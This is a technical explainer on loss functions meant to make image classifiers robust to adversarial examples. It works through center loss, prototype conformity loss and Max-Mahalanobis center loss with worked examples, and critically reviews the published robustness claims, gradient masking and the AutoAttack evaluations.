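$$\Delta c_k = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(c_k - \phi(x_i))}{1 + n_k}, \qquad c_k \leftarrow c_k - \alpha\,\Delta c_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images of class $k$ in the batch, and α, between 0 and 1, limits the effect of a few mislabelled images. The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero when a class is missing from the batch; its center then stays unchanged.

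Suppose the center for "cat" is at (1, 0), α is 0.5, and the batch contains two cats with features (4, 3) and (4, 0). The differences $c_k - \phi(x_i)$ are (−3, −3) and (−3, 0), which sum to (−6, −3). Dividing by 3 gives (−2, −1), and multiplying by α gives (−1, −0.5), so the center moves to (2, 0.5), a third of the way to the cats' average of (4, 1.5).

Center loss also moves the features. The gradient for the first cat is (3, 3), so if its features could move freely, a step of size 0.1 with λ = 1 would take them from (4, 3) to (3.7, 2.7). With λ = 0.003, the value in Wen and colleagues' main face experiments, each coordinate would change by less than 0.001. In practice, the gradient updates the network's weights, which all images share, so no image's features move independently.

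Adding center loss to cross-entropy raised accuracy from 97.37% to 99.28% on a standard test of whether two face photographs show the same person. Accuracy stayed fairly stable over a wide range of λ.

### Why center loss needs cross-entropy

Each term in $L_C$ involves only one class, so a network that gave every picture the same features, with every center at that point, would have a center loss of zero but be useless as a classifier. Wen and colleagues report that training on center loss alone does shrink the features and centers to zero. Cross-entropy prevents this collapse because it is low only when the correct class's logit exceeds the others, which is impossible for pictures of different classes if they all have the same features.

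Cross-entropy keeps the logits apart, but a network can still shrink its features without changing the logits if the final layer's weights grow to match. Halving all the features and centers this way makes the network no more robust, yet it cuts the center loss to a quarter, from 13.5 to about 3.4 for the two cats. Most training recipes penalise large weights, which limits this shortcut but doesn't eliminate it. A low center loss is therefore weak evidence of separation, which requires the spread within a class to shrink relative to the distance between classes.

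Even that would not guarantee robustness, because the loss constrains features only at the training pictures. Neither part of the loss measures how strongly the network amplifies a small change to a picture.

Center loss might still reduce that amplification indirectly. To map many different cats to nearly the same point, a network must become less sensitive to the ways cats differ. It would also resist adversarial perturbations if they resembled those natural differences, but that resemblance has to be tested experimentally.

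### The reported gain in robustness

Earlier work had used center loss to detect adversarial examples. Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, found that it helped detect FGSM examples on MNIST, though less than their own loss did.

Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018), in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*, wanted the network to classify adversarial examples correctly. They hypothesised that adversarial examples exist partly because features vary too much within a class and too little between classes, and that compact, widely separated clusters would leave less room for them. They added center loss to cross-entropy with λ = 1 and tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using networks including VGG-19, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-40, whose numbers give their depth in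 layers. They trained each network five times per setting and used t-tests to check whether the differences were larger than chance would explain.

Two of the attacks were PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, much as He and colleagues did in their tests of weak defences. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, center loss raised accuracy from 0.81% to 29.26% under PGD and from 0% to 59.57% under Carlini-Wagner. These are large gains for a loss that adds almost no computation to training and uses no adversarial examples.

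The Carlini-Wagner figure of 59.57% is high enough to raise doubt. In its usual form, the attack has no limit on the size of the change. It keeps enlarging the change until the label flips, so it should eventually succeed on every picture, and a more robust network is one that needs larger changes. If Agarwal and colleagues capped the change, the figure means little unless the cap is known. If they did not, the attack should not have failed on most pictures, and the fault is in the attack. They give no ε or number of steps for either attack, so it is unclear whether they used a cap.

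With center loss, DenseNet-40 reached only 0.18% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner on the same data, compared with 60% for ResNet-18. A difference in design could make center loss somewhat less effective, but a gap this large is hard to explain if compact features are what stops the attack. It would be easier to explain if the loss had made ResNet-18 hard to attack with one particular optimiser and choice of settings.

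The five runs and the t-tests guard against a lucky training run, but not against an attack that gets stuck on this type of network. Such an attack will get stuck on all five copies, and the difference from ordinary training will look highly significant.

### The single-pixel attack

Agarwal and colleagues also tried a black-box attack that changes a single pixel and uses no gradients. Center loss brought little or no improvement against this attack, and it sometimes made the network less robust on CIFAR-100.

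A large gain against gradient attacks with no gain against a gradient-free one is expected from gradient masking but does not prove it, because the attacks here have different limits. The warning sign that Athalye and colleagues describe is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack under the same limits. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every colour value slightly. The single-pixel attack can turn one pixel from black to white, which is far outside that budget, but cannot change the other 1,023. The two changes can be the same size in L2 distance, about 1.7. A network could genuinely resist faint changes everywhere and still fail when one pixel changes completely.

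The lack of benefit against single-pixel changes counts against the hypothesis that compact clusters leave less room for adversarial examples in general. Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training on L∞ examples gives only limited robustness to other kinds of change, which is unsurprising because the network was trained on only one kind. That explanation doesn't apply here, because ordinary training with center loss uses no adversarial examples.

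A gradient-free attack under the same L∞ limit as PGD would test for masking much more directly.

### A second test of center loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues ran such a test in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), using center loss as a baseline for their own loss. They trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at ε = 8/255 with PGD and SPSA. SPSA estimates the gradient by making small random changes to the picture and observing how the output responds. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

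| Test | Cross-entropy alone | With center loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| PGD, 50 steps, untargeted | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| PGD, 50 steps, targeted | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| SPSA, untargeted | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| SPSA, targeted | 12.3% | 21.2% |

Center loss appears to help a little against three of the four attacks, but an attacker may choose the method, and targeted PGD leaves both networks with at most 1% accuracy. Accuracy is higher under SPSA only because SPSA is the weaker attack on these networks. Center loss also made little difference to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Pang and colleagues scored by the average L2 change it needed. That change was 0.07 with either loss when the attack was untargeted, and 0.12 against 0.13 when it was targeted.

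Untargeted PGD did worse than targeted PGD here, although its task is easier. On the network trained with cross-entropy alone, it also did worse than SPSA with the same budget, which does meet Athalye and colleagues' warning sign. The likely cause is that gradients vanish when a network is very confident. Even ordinary training can therefore mask gradients slightly, so a difference of a few points under untargeted PGD may reflect how well the attack works on each network. On CIFAR-100, center loss led by 2.2 points under ten-step untargeted PGD (10.2% to 8.0%), but by only 0.4 points under untargeted SPSA (2.3% to 1.9%).

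Pang and colleagues concluded that center loss "could not lead to reliable robustness". They stood to benefit from a weak baseline, but they also ran these attacks on a network trained with plain cross-entropy, and the two networks were almost equally fragile.

Pang and colleagues took their settings from Wen and colleagues, who mostly used λ = 0.003, so their test does not exactly repeat that of Agarwal and colleagues, who used λ = 1, more than 300 times as much. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the features, which differs between networks. Still, the lighter weight may have changed the features too little to affect robustness. The results of Pang and colleagues make it unlikely that center loss at its usual strength does much for robustness, but they do not rule out an effect at λ = 1.

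Other work does not settle the matter. In October 2019, Smith still listed center loss among the methods whose benefit for robustness nobody had demonstrated, apparently unaware of Agarwal and colleagues' experiments. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2020) reported strong gains from center loss in *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, but they applied it at several layers at once. Nobody has yet independently repeated the ResNet-18 result at λ = 1 with a stated budget and a targeted attack.

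### Center loss with adversarial training

Agarwal and colleagues also combined center loss with adversarial training. They generated the training examples with the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point, and tested the networks against the same attack.

| Data and network | Adversarial training alone | With center loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 61.39% | 65.78% | +4.39 points |
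| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 44.48% | 35.86% | −8.62 points |

If the paper used all 10,000 test images, the sampling error of each difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so the choice of images doesn't explain either difference. But the paper reports only one figure per model here, whereas its other experiments used five runs, and two networks trained with the same loss can also differ by chance.

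The attack was weak as well. A network trained on BIM examples and then tested on them may handle them better than other examples within the same budget. Agarwal and colleagues again give no ε or number of steps. For comparison, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD at 8/255. The VGG-19 here kept 61.39%, and the DenseNet-40 kept 44.48% on a task with ten times as many classes, so the attack probably used a smaller budget or a less thorough search.

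These experiments do not show how center loss and adversarial training interact, because the tests of center loss alone used different attacks. Even so, the combination did worse on CIFAR-100 than adversarial training alone. A weak attack is unlikely to explain the drop, because weak attacks usually make a defence look better than it is. It could explain the drop only if it overstated the robustness of the network without center loss even more.

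The update rule may explain the difference between the datasets. When a batch has $n_k$ images of a class, the center moves a fraction $\alpha n_k/(n_k+1)$ of the way to the average of their features. In a batch of 128, a common size, each CIFAR-10 class has about 13 images, and with α = 0.5 its center moves 46% of the way to a fairly stable average. A CIFAR-100 class has only one or two images, and none in more than a quarter of batches, so its center follows individual images and lags behind when the network changes. Adversarial training would make this worse by scattering the features further, so center loss may have been pulling them towards poor targets. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this explanation or train DenseNet-40 with other values of λ to see whether a smaller one would have avoided the drop in performance.

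## Prototype conformity loss and its failure under stronger attacks

Center loss pulls each picture towards the center of its class but does not push classes apart. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) added that push in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* and applied the loss at several depths of the network. They argued that adversarial examples exist mainly because different classes lie too close together in feature space. Without adversarial training, their loss raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from almost zero to 27.2%. A year later, stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of a network trained with the same loss to 0.28%.

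### The loss term by term

Mustafa and colleagues call a class center a prototype, hence the name prototype conformity loss. With $K$ classes, it is

$$L_{PC} = \sum_i \Big\{ \|\phi(x_i)-c_{y_i}\|_2 - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y_i}\big(\|\phi(x_i)-c_j\|_2 + \|c_{y_i}-c_j\|_2\big)\Big\}$$

The loss adds the distance from an image's features to the center of its own class, $\|\phi(x_i)-c_{y_i}\|_2$, as in center loss. It subtracts the distance from those features to another class's center and the distance between the two centers, so minimising the loss favours increasing both. Dividing by $K-1$ averages these subtracted distances over the wrong classes. The optimiser learns the centers together with the network's weights.

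Suppose the centers for cat, dog and ship are at (0, 0), (7, 0) and (0, 4), and a picture of a cat has features (3, 0). The picture is 3 away from the cat center, 4 from the dog center and 5 from the ship center. The cat center itself is 7 from the dog center and 4 from the ship center. The loss for this picture is therefore

$$3 - \frac{4+5}{2} - \frac{7+4}{2} = -7$$

If the picture's features move to the cat center, the loss falls to 0 − 5.5 − 5.5 = −11. While the centers stay fixed, no other position gives a lower loss, because moving the features further from the dog and ship centers would move them at least as far from the cat center.

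By contrast, no position of the centers minimizes the loss. Doubling every coordinate in the example takes the loss from −7 to −14, and doubling again takes it to −28. A network can therefore keep lowering the loss by enlarging its features. This does not improve robustness if the final layer's weights shrink to match. If those weights stay the same, the logits grow and the network becomes more confident, which can make its gradients harder to use.

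In the 2020 journal version, Mustafa and colleagues square all the distances, which changes how the loss behaves. The gradient with respect to a picture's features becomes

$$\frac{\partial L_{PC}}{\partial \phi(x_i)} = 2\Big(\phi(x_i) - c_{y_i} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y_i}(\phi(x_i)-c_j)\Big) = 2\,(\bar c - c_{y_i})$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of the other classes' centers. The picture's own features cancel out. In the example the gradient is (7, 4), so training pushes the features in the direction (−7, −4). It pushes every cat equally hard in that direction, including one that already lies at the cat center or beyond it. The squared loss moves the whole class away from the others but does not directly draw its members together, so any tightening has to come from cross-entropy or from the way the network's weights link one picture to another.

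The two papers report the same accuracies for the main experiments, so one of the formulas probably does not describe the loss that produced them.

### Several depths and a long training run

For CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues used ResNet-110 and numbered its layers 1 to 6. Layers 2 to 4 are large blocks of smaller layers, and layer 6 is the final classification layer. They applied the loss after layers 3, 4 and 5, with a separate set of centers at each depth. Small side branches turn the output of the earlier blocks into vectors short enough to compare with a center. The idea is that an adversarial change grows as it passes through the network, so separating the classes early should leave it less room to grow.

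Mustafa and colleagues first trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) on cross-entropy alone, which makes clusters form faster, according to their code page. They then trained for 300 epochs on the sum of cross-entropy and the prototype losses. An epoch took about 103 seconds with the prototype loss and 26 with cross-entropy.

They also tested where the loss has the most effect, using PGD at ε = 0.03:

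| Where the loss acts | PGD | FGSM | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.01% | 21.40% | 90.80% |
| Layer 1 | 0.01% | 23.71% | 74.30% |
| Layer 2 | 8.04% | 30.96% | 81.92% |
| Layer 3 | 10.47% | 33.74% | 88.75% |
| Layer 4 | 11.90% | 39.90% | 90.51% |
| Layer 5 | 13.56% | 47.02% | 91.11% |
| Layers 4 and 5 | 20.70% | 55.36% | 90.63% |
| Layers 3, 4 and 5 | 27.23% | 67.71% | 90.45% |

Layer 1 mostly detects edges and colours, which cats and dogs share, and forcing it to separate the classes lowers clean accuracy by 16 points with no gain under PGD. The loss works better on deeper layers, and using it on three layers together works about twice as well as using it on layer 5 alone. Even on these figures, the gains from different layers partly overlap. If the gains from layers 4 and 5 added, the pair would reach about 25%, but it reached 20.7%.

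### The promised guarantee

Mustafa and colleagues support the loss with a geometric argument. An attacker with budget ε can move a picture's features anywhere within the set

$$P_\epsilon(x) = \{\phi(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

which they call the adversarial polytope. Let $r$ be the greatest distance from the center of such a region to its edge, and $D$ the distance between the two closest samples of different classes. Their Proposition 2 states that if $D > 2r$, the classifier is guaranteed to resist every perturbation within the budget.

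Two balls of radius $r$ cannot overlap if their centers are more than $2r$ apart. But a classifier can still lack robustness when the balls are separate, because its decision boundary may pass through one of them. Suppose a network has a single feature, with a cat at 0, a dog at 10 and $r = 2$. The balls are separate, since 10 is more than 4. If the final layer puts the boundary at 1, however, an attacker can move the cat to 2 and have it classified as a dog. If the class centers were also at 0 and 10, assigning each picture to the nearest center would put the boundary at 5. Mustafa and colleagues found that this rule performed as well as the ordinary softmax classifier, but they used softmax for their tests.

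The more serious problem is that $r$ depends on the trained network. If $\phi$ magnifies changes to the image by a factor of at most $L$, then $r$ can be as large as $L\epsilon$, and the loss does not limit $L$. Multiplying all the features by ten multiplies both $D$ and $r$ by ten, so a network that fails the condition still fails it, even though its prototype loss may be far lower.

Pure rescaling is the extreme case, but separating the classes always tends to increase $L$. The pixel distance between a given cat and a given dog does not change during training, so once their features are far enough apart, the features must change more steeply somewhere between the two pictures. In a robust network, this steep change would happen midway, well outside either picture's perturbation budget. The prototype loss depends only on the features of the training pictures themselves, so it is just as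 low if the steep change begins right next to the cat.

Using the proposition as a guarantee requires an upper bound on $r$ for every image, including test images. Finding $r$ exactly means searching all permitted perturbations, which is as hard as the attacker's problem. Mustafa and colleagues did not calculate $r$, and the accuracies they report were measured under attack. Even so, the journal version describes the class centers moving apart during training as "resulting in a guaranteed robustness against adversarial attacks".

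### The reported robustness

These are the main results on CIFAR-10, at ε = 0.03 for every attack except Carlini-Wagner, which has no fixed budget:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Prototype loss | Prototype loss with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.80% | 90.45% | 91.89% |
| FGSM | 21.4% | 67.7% | 74.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.6% | 37.3% | 51.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01% | 27.2% | 46.7% |
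| PGD, transferred from VGG-19 | 29.1% | 76.4% | 88.8% |

Mustafa and colleagues presented the prototype conformity loss as a large advance over earlier defences, but in their own comparison it was weaker than Mądry and colleagues' method when used without adversarial training. Under PGD at ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 39.3% with the prototype loss and 48.5% with Mądry and colleagues' network. The journal version adds a comparison on MNIST at ε = 0.15, where accuracy was 62.5% with the prototype loss and 93.7% with Mądry and colleagues' network. Adding adversarial training to the prototype loss raised its MNIST accuracy only to 80.2%.

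The clean accuracy in the last column is also odd, because adversarial training usually lowers it by several points but here raised it by more than one. Mustafa and colleagues mixed clean images with adversarial ones during training, which would reduce the usual drop. The adversarial images may also have been too easy.

The PGD attack was weak too. According to the conference paper, it took ten steps of ε/10, so it could move each colour value by at most ε. PGD starts from a random point in the permitted range, which runs from −ε to +ε, so about half of the values start too far from their target edge to reach it. Even if every step goes the right way, the average change in the intended direction is only three quarters of ε. The journal version gives the step size as ε/4, which removes this limit, but ten steps are still few for getting around obstacles in the loss.

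### Contrastive and triplet loss

The journal version also compares prototype loss with other ways of separating classes. Contrastive loss works on pairs of pictures. With $d$ for the distance between their features, and $s = 1$ for two pictures of one class and $s = 0$ otherwise, it is

$$L_{\mathrm{con}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s\,d^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)\max(0,\,M-d)^2$$

The loss pulls images of the same class together at any distance, but pushes images of different classes apart only when they are closer than $M$. If $M = 5$, a cat image and a dog image at distance 3 add ½ × (5 − 3)² = 2 to the loss, and at distance 5 they add nothing.

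Triplet loss compares a picture $a$, the anchor, with a picture $p$ of the same class and a picture $n$ of a different one:

$$L_{\mathrm{tri}} = \max\big(0,\; M + \|\phi(a)-\phi(p)\|_2^2 - \|\phi(a)-\phi(n)\|_2^2\big)$$

This loss depends only on relative distances. If a cat is 3 away from another cat and 4 away from a dog, and $M = 10$, the loss is 10 + 9 − 16 = 3. It reaches zero once the squared distance to the dog exceeds the squared distance to the other cat by 10. Both losses stop changing the distances once their margin is met, whereas prototype loss keeps changing them.

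Mustafa and colleagues applied each loss at the same three depths of ResNet-110 and tested the networks at ε = 8/255:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.80% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Center | 86.29% | 6.93% | 6.1% |
| Contrastive | 86.9% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Triplet | 89.75% | 25.51% | 9.1% |
| Prototype | 90.45% | 27.2% | 25.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the losses that push classes apart performed similarly to one another and much better than center loss, which only pulls examples toward their own class center. Prototype loss beat triplet loss by 1.7 points, but with only one result reported per loss, a second training run could plausibly reverse that order. On CIFAR-100 the lead is nearly 17 points. Mustafa and colleagues attribute it to the explicit push between classes, but contrastive and triplet loss also push classes apart. A likelier explanation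 is that prototype loss compares every image with all 100 class centers at once, while a pair or triplet involves at most two classes.

The contrastive-loss and triplet-loss networks were trained without a final classification layer. PGD normally follows the gradient of a loss computed from that layer's logits, so the attacks on these networks must have differed from the attack on the prototype network. All the figures also come from ten-step PGD, so the ranking of the losses may reflect how much each one hinders a short attack rather than how robust it makes the network.

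### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein included one of Mustafa and colleagues' networks in their tests of published defences. It had 89.16% clean accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 32.32% at ε = 8/255. These are the results on all 10,000 test images:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 33.91% |
| APGD-CE | 8.16% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 1.13% |
| Targeted FAB | 0.71% |
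| AutoAttack (all four) | 0.28% |

The network trained with prototype conformity loss classified only 28 pictures correctly under all four attacks. An ordinary network also has essentially no robust accuracy at this perturbation budget, so almost all of the apparent gain from the loss came from the choice of attack used to measure it.

Croce and Hein probably tested the version of the network trained without adversarial examples. They list figures of 89.16% and 32.32%, which appear in neither of Mustafa and colleagues' papers, and their appendix lists the network as a ResNet-110 and its source as publicly available. The code page gives results for only one defended network, which was trained without adversarial examples and had similar figures of 89.55% clean accuracy and 31.10% under PGD. The adversarially trained network had 91.89% and 46.7%. AutoAttack's result refutes the claim that the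 loss makes a network robust by itself, but it is not a direct test of the 46.7%.

### How high confidence hides the gradient

A loss that keeps pushing features outwards can produce very large logits, and cross-entropy then becomes a poor guide for an attacker. With only two classes, $p_i = 1 - p_y$, so the general formula for the gradient of cross-entropy reduces to

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x(z_y - z_i), \qquad 1-p_y = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,z_y-z_i}}$$

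The gradient points in the direction that most quickly reduces the correct class's lead, which is what the attacker wants. Only its length depends on the network's confidence, through the factor $1-p_y$, which is 0.12 at a lead of 2 and about 0.000017 at a lead of 11.

Under an L∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient does not weaken the attack, but rounding can. When the correct logit leads the others by about 17, 32-bit arithmetic stores $p_y$ as exactly 1. The part of the gradient that lowers the correct logit then disappears, leaving only the part that raises the wrong ones. Croce and Hein note that 32-bit arithmetic can represent powers of two down to roughly $2^{-127}$, which corresponds to a lead of 88. Somewhere beyond that lead, the rest of the gradient also becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

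Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a network from Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 images, with the network's logits divided by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The attack had almost no success on the original logits but was far more successful once they were scaled down.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, found the same dependence on logit scale in a network trained with TRADES. Multiplying its logits by factors between 0.001 and 1,000 greatly changed its accuracy under PGD. They replace each logit with the cosine of the angle between the features and that class's weight vector. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so in the two-class case the correct class's lead cannot exceed 2 and the factor $1-p_y$ cannot fall below about 0.12. FAB avoids the problem by following the gradients of differences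 between logits. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that rescaling the logits does not change FAB's output.

### Was this the cause here?

Vanishing gradients do not explain most of the fall from 32% to 0.28%. Croce and Hein ran PGD on every network with different losses and step sizes, using 100 steps and five random starts. If the network's high confidence had made the gradients vanish, attacks using the DLR loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits, should have succeeded much more often than attacks using cross-entropy.

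| Network | Loss PGD maximised | Steps of ε/10 | Steps of ε/4 | Steps of 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | DLR | 57.45% | 51.99% | 44.62% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | DLR | 22.16% | 17.10% | 4.90% |

On Atzmon and colleagues' network, changing the attack's step size made no difference with cross-entropy because the gradient was zero, but switching to the DLR loss made the attack much stronger. On Mustafa and colleagues' network, the step size mattered most, and DLR did slightly worse than cross-entropy.

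Plain PGD on cross-entropy was enough to break most of the defence. With the conference paper's step size, 100 steps and five starts reduced accuracy to 17.04%, about half the reported figure. A step size of 2ε reduced it to 4.39%. Targeting specific wrong classes removed much of the remaining accuracy. Untargeted APGD with the DLR loss left 4.54%, while trying nine target classes in turn left 1.13%.

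It is strange that steps of 2ε work best, because each is as wide as the whole permitted range. Every colour value with a nonzero gradient jumps to one of its two limits, so the attack moves between extreme versions of the picture. Croce and Hein describe PGD with this step size as an informed random search. They suspect that defences on which it works best have made the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps. A small-step attack on such a network could get stuck on a minor peak of the loss that large jumps pass over. This is still gradient masking, but it comes from a rough loss surface, so dividing the logits would not fix it.

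Evaluators can check for a rough loss surface by plotting it. Zhang and colleagues did this for Ensemble Everything Everywhere over a two-dimensional slice of image space, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface had so many spikes that they thought plain gradient steps were unlikely to work.

### Why the authors' checks missed it

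Mustafa and colleagues did look for gradient masking, using three of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues describe, and found none.

They checked for gradient masking by testing whether iterated attacks beat single-step ones. Their network passed easily, with 27.2% accuracy under PGD and 67.7% under FGSM. But an iterated attack can beat FGSM and still be far weaker than the strongest possible attack, and the check only catches masking so severe that extra steps don't help. Running more steps until the accuracy stopped falling would have exposed the problem.

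They also checked that black-box attacks were weaker than white-box ones. Their black-box attack transferred adversarial images from a VGG-19 network trained only on clean images, and it left accuracy at 76.4%. Attacks often transfer poorly between such different networks, so ten-step PGD could easily do better. A stronger black-box attack might not have exposed the problem either. Square Attack, which queries the target network directly, left accuracy at 33.91% in Croce and Hein's tests, slightly above the 32.32% they list as reported. A network can therefore pass this check when both attacks are too weak.

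Finally, Mustafa and colleagues checked that their network's accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticises another defence whose designers cited a steep fall in accuracy as evidence against masking, although accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every picture plain grey, so the remaining accuracy was a sign of masking. Mustafa and colleagues' network did reach zero, which shows that the attack works at large budgets but not that it finds most of the adversarial examples at 8/255.

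A further test attacked the sum of cross-entropy and the prototype loss, with access to the class centers. Accuracy under PGD fell only from 27.2% to 27.09% without adversarial training and from 46.7% to 44.75% with it. Including the prototype loss adapted the attack to the defence, but this mattered little because the network predicts from its logits and does not use the class centers at test time. Moving an image away from its center helps the attacker only if the logits change too. The attacker also needed more steps, larger steps and target classes, but the test kept the attack short and untargeted.

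Later work combines pulling and pushing with adversarial training. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) trains the features on both clean and adversarial images but updates the class centers using only clean ones, which keeps the centers stable. It reports higher clean accuracy than competing methods but describes its robustness only as competitive.

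## Max-Mahalanobis center loss: class centers fixed in advance

Center loss needs cross-entropy to keep the features from shrinking to a point, and prototype conformity loss can fall without limit as the features grow. Pang and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing the class centers before training and never moving them. Their Max-Mahalanobis center loss (MMC) is half the squared distance from a picture's features to the preset center $\mu_y$ of its class:

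$$L_{\mathrm{MMC}}(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\phi(x)-\mu_y\|_2^2$$

The loss has no cross-entropy term and no λ to tune, and the network has no final layer to learn. The trained network assigns each picture to the class whose center is nearest to its features. The name refers to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two groups are relative to their spread. The preset centers maximize the smallest such distance between any two classes.

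### Placing the centers

All the centers have the same length $r$, which Pang and colleagues set to 10, so only their directions remain to be chosen. The aim is to make the smallest angle between any two of them as large as possible. Since a squared length cannot be negative,

$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_k \mu_k\Big\|^2 = K r^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\mu_i^\top\mu_j$$

The last sum has $K(K-1)$ terms, so their average is at least $-r^2/(K-1)$, and the largest term cannot be below the average. The best arrangement therefore gives every pair of centers the same inner product, $-r^2/(K-1)$, or a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$. Two centers point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. In general, the centers form a regular simplex, which needs at least $K-1$ features.

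With three classes in the plane, the cosine between any two centers is −1/2 and the angle is 120°. The first center is at (1, 0). The second must have an inner product of −0.5 with the first, so its first coordinate is −0.5, and unit length then gives a second coordinate of 0.866. The third center's first coordinate is also −0.5, and its inner product with the second, $0.25 + 0.866\,b$, must equal −0.5, so $b = -0.866$. Multiplying by 10 puts cat at (10, 0), dog at (−5, 8.66) and ship at (−5, −8.66). The algorithm that Pang and colleagues use fills in the coordinates one at a time in this way for any number of classes.

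Suppose a picture of a cat has features (4, 3). Its squared distance is 45 to the cat center, 113 to the dog center and 217 to the ship center, so the network already classifies it correctly. The loss is still 22.5, with a gradient of (−6, 3), so gradient descent keeps moving the features towards the cat center at (10, 0), where the loss is zero.

Learned centers can drift together or lag behind the features, which may have hurt center loss on CIFAR-100. Fixed centers avoid both problems, but every pair of classes has to be equally far apart, so cats must lie as far from dogs as from ships. Pang and colleagues proposed placing related classes closer together on CIFAR-100, whose classes fall into 20 groups of five, and letting each center move a little from its preset position, but they tested neither idea.

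Fixing the centers also stops the network from lowering the loss by enlarging its features. With ten classes and $r = 10$, the centers are 14.9 apart, so features at their own center must move at least 7.45 before the label changes. This fixes the margin $m$, but like the earlier losses, the center loss does not limit the amplification factor $L$.

### The 2018 forerunner

The centers come from Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*. They assumed that the features of each class form a round Gaussian cloud of the same width, and measured robustness by the average distance from a random point in one cloud to the boundary with another. For well-separated clouds this is about half the distance between their centers. They proved that with $K$ centers of length at most $r$ that sum to zero, the smallest half-distance is at most

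$$r\sqrt{\frac{K}{2(K-1)}}$$

and that only the simplex reaches this limit. For ten centers of length 10, this gives the same 7.45. The proof concerns only distances between features, although Pang, Du and Zhu expected the robustness to carry over to pixels.

They kept cross-entropy for training and used the negative squared distances to the centers as logits. Because all the centers have the same length, this is equivalent to an ordinary final layer with frozen weights. On CIFAR-10 under BIM, they reported 91.2% accuracy at a budget of 0.04, compared with 5.5% for an ordinary network. At 0.20, which lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 51 levels, the figures were 89.7% and 4.2%.

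Another result in the same paper shows that these figures are far too high. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the network on nearly every picture, with a typical change of 2.8 levels per colour value. Most changes that small would fit well within a budget of 51 levels, so BIM must have missed them. When Pang and colleagues retested the 2018 loss at 8/255, a smaller budget than 0.04, targeted PGD with ten steps reduced accuracy to at most 1%.

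### The argument from sample density

Pang and colleagues blamed the softmax function for the weakness of cross-entropy training. They started from Schmidt and colleagues' theoretical result that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an ordinary one. Since new pictures are expensive, they wanted to pack the features of existing pictures more densely, so that each would have enough neighbours of its own class for robust learning.

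They define sample density as the number of training pictures in a small region of feature space divided by the region's volume. Under their loss, all pictures of class $k$ with loss $\ell$ lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{2\ell}$ around the center. For $d$ features, they derive a density proportional to

$$\frac{N_k\,p_k(\ell)}{\ell^{(d-1)/2}}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training pictures in the class and $p_k(\ell)$ describes how often a loss of $\ell$ occurs. (The exponent should be $(d-2)/2$, because a given step in the loss covers a thicker shell near the center, but this hardly matters when $d$ is large.) As the loss falls, the pictures crowd into a rapidly shrinking volume. With 64 features, halving every distance to the center divides the volume by $2^{64}$.

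Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits. If one rival class $j$ dominates the wrong answers, pictures with equal loss lie on a flat surface where $(w_y - w_j)^\top\phi(x)$ has a fixed value. This surface extends without limit, so pictures with the same loss can be far apart. Moving further from the boundary always lowers the loss. Pang and colleagues also find that the density of pictures in feature space depends on how many share both a class and a closest rival. With $N$ pictures and $K$ classes, that is about $N/K^2$ on average, against $N/K$ for their own loss. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million training pictures and 1,000 classes, these averages are about 1.3 and 1,300.

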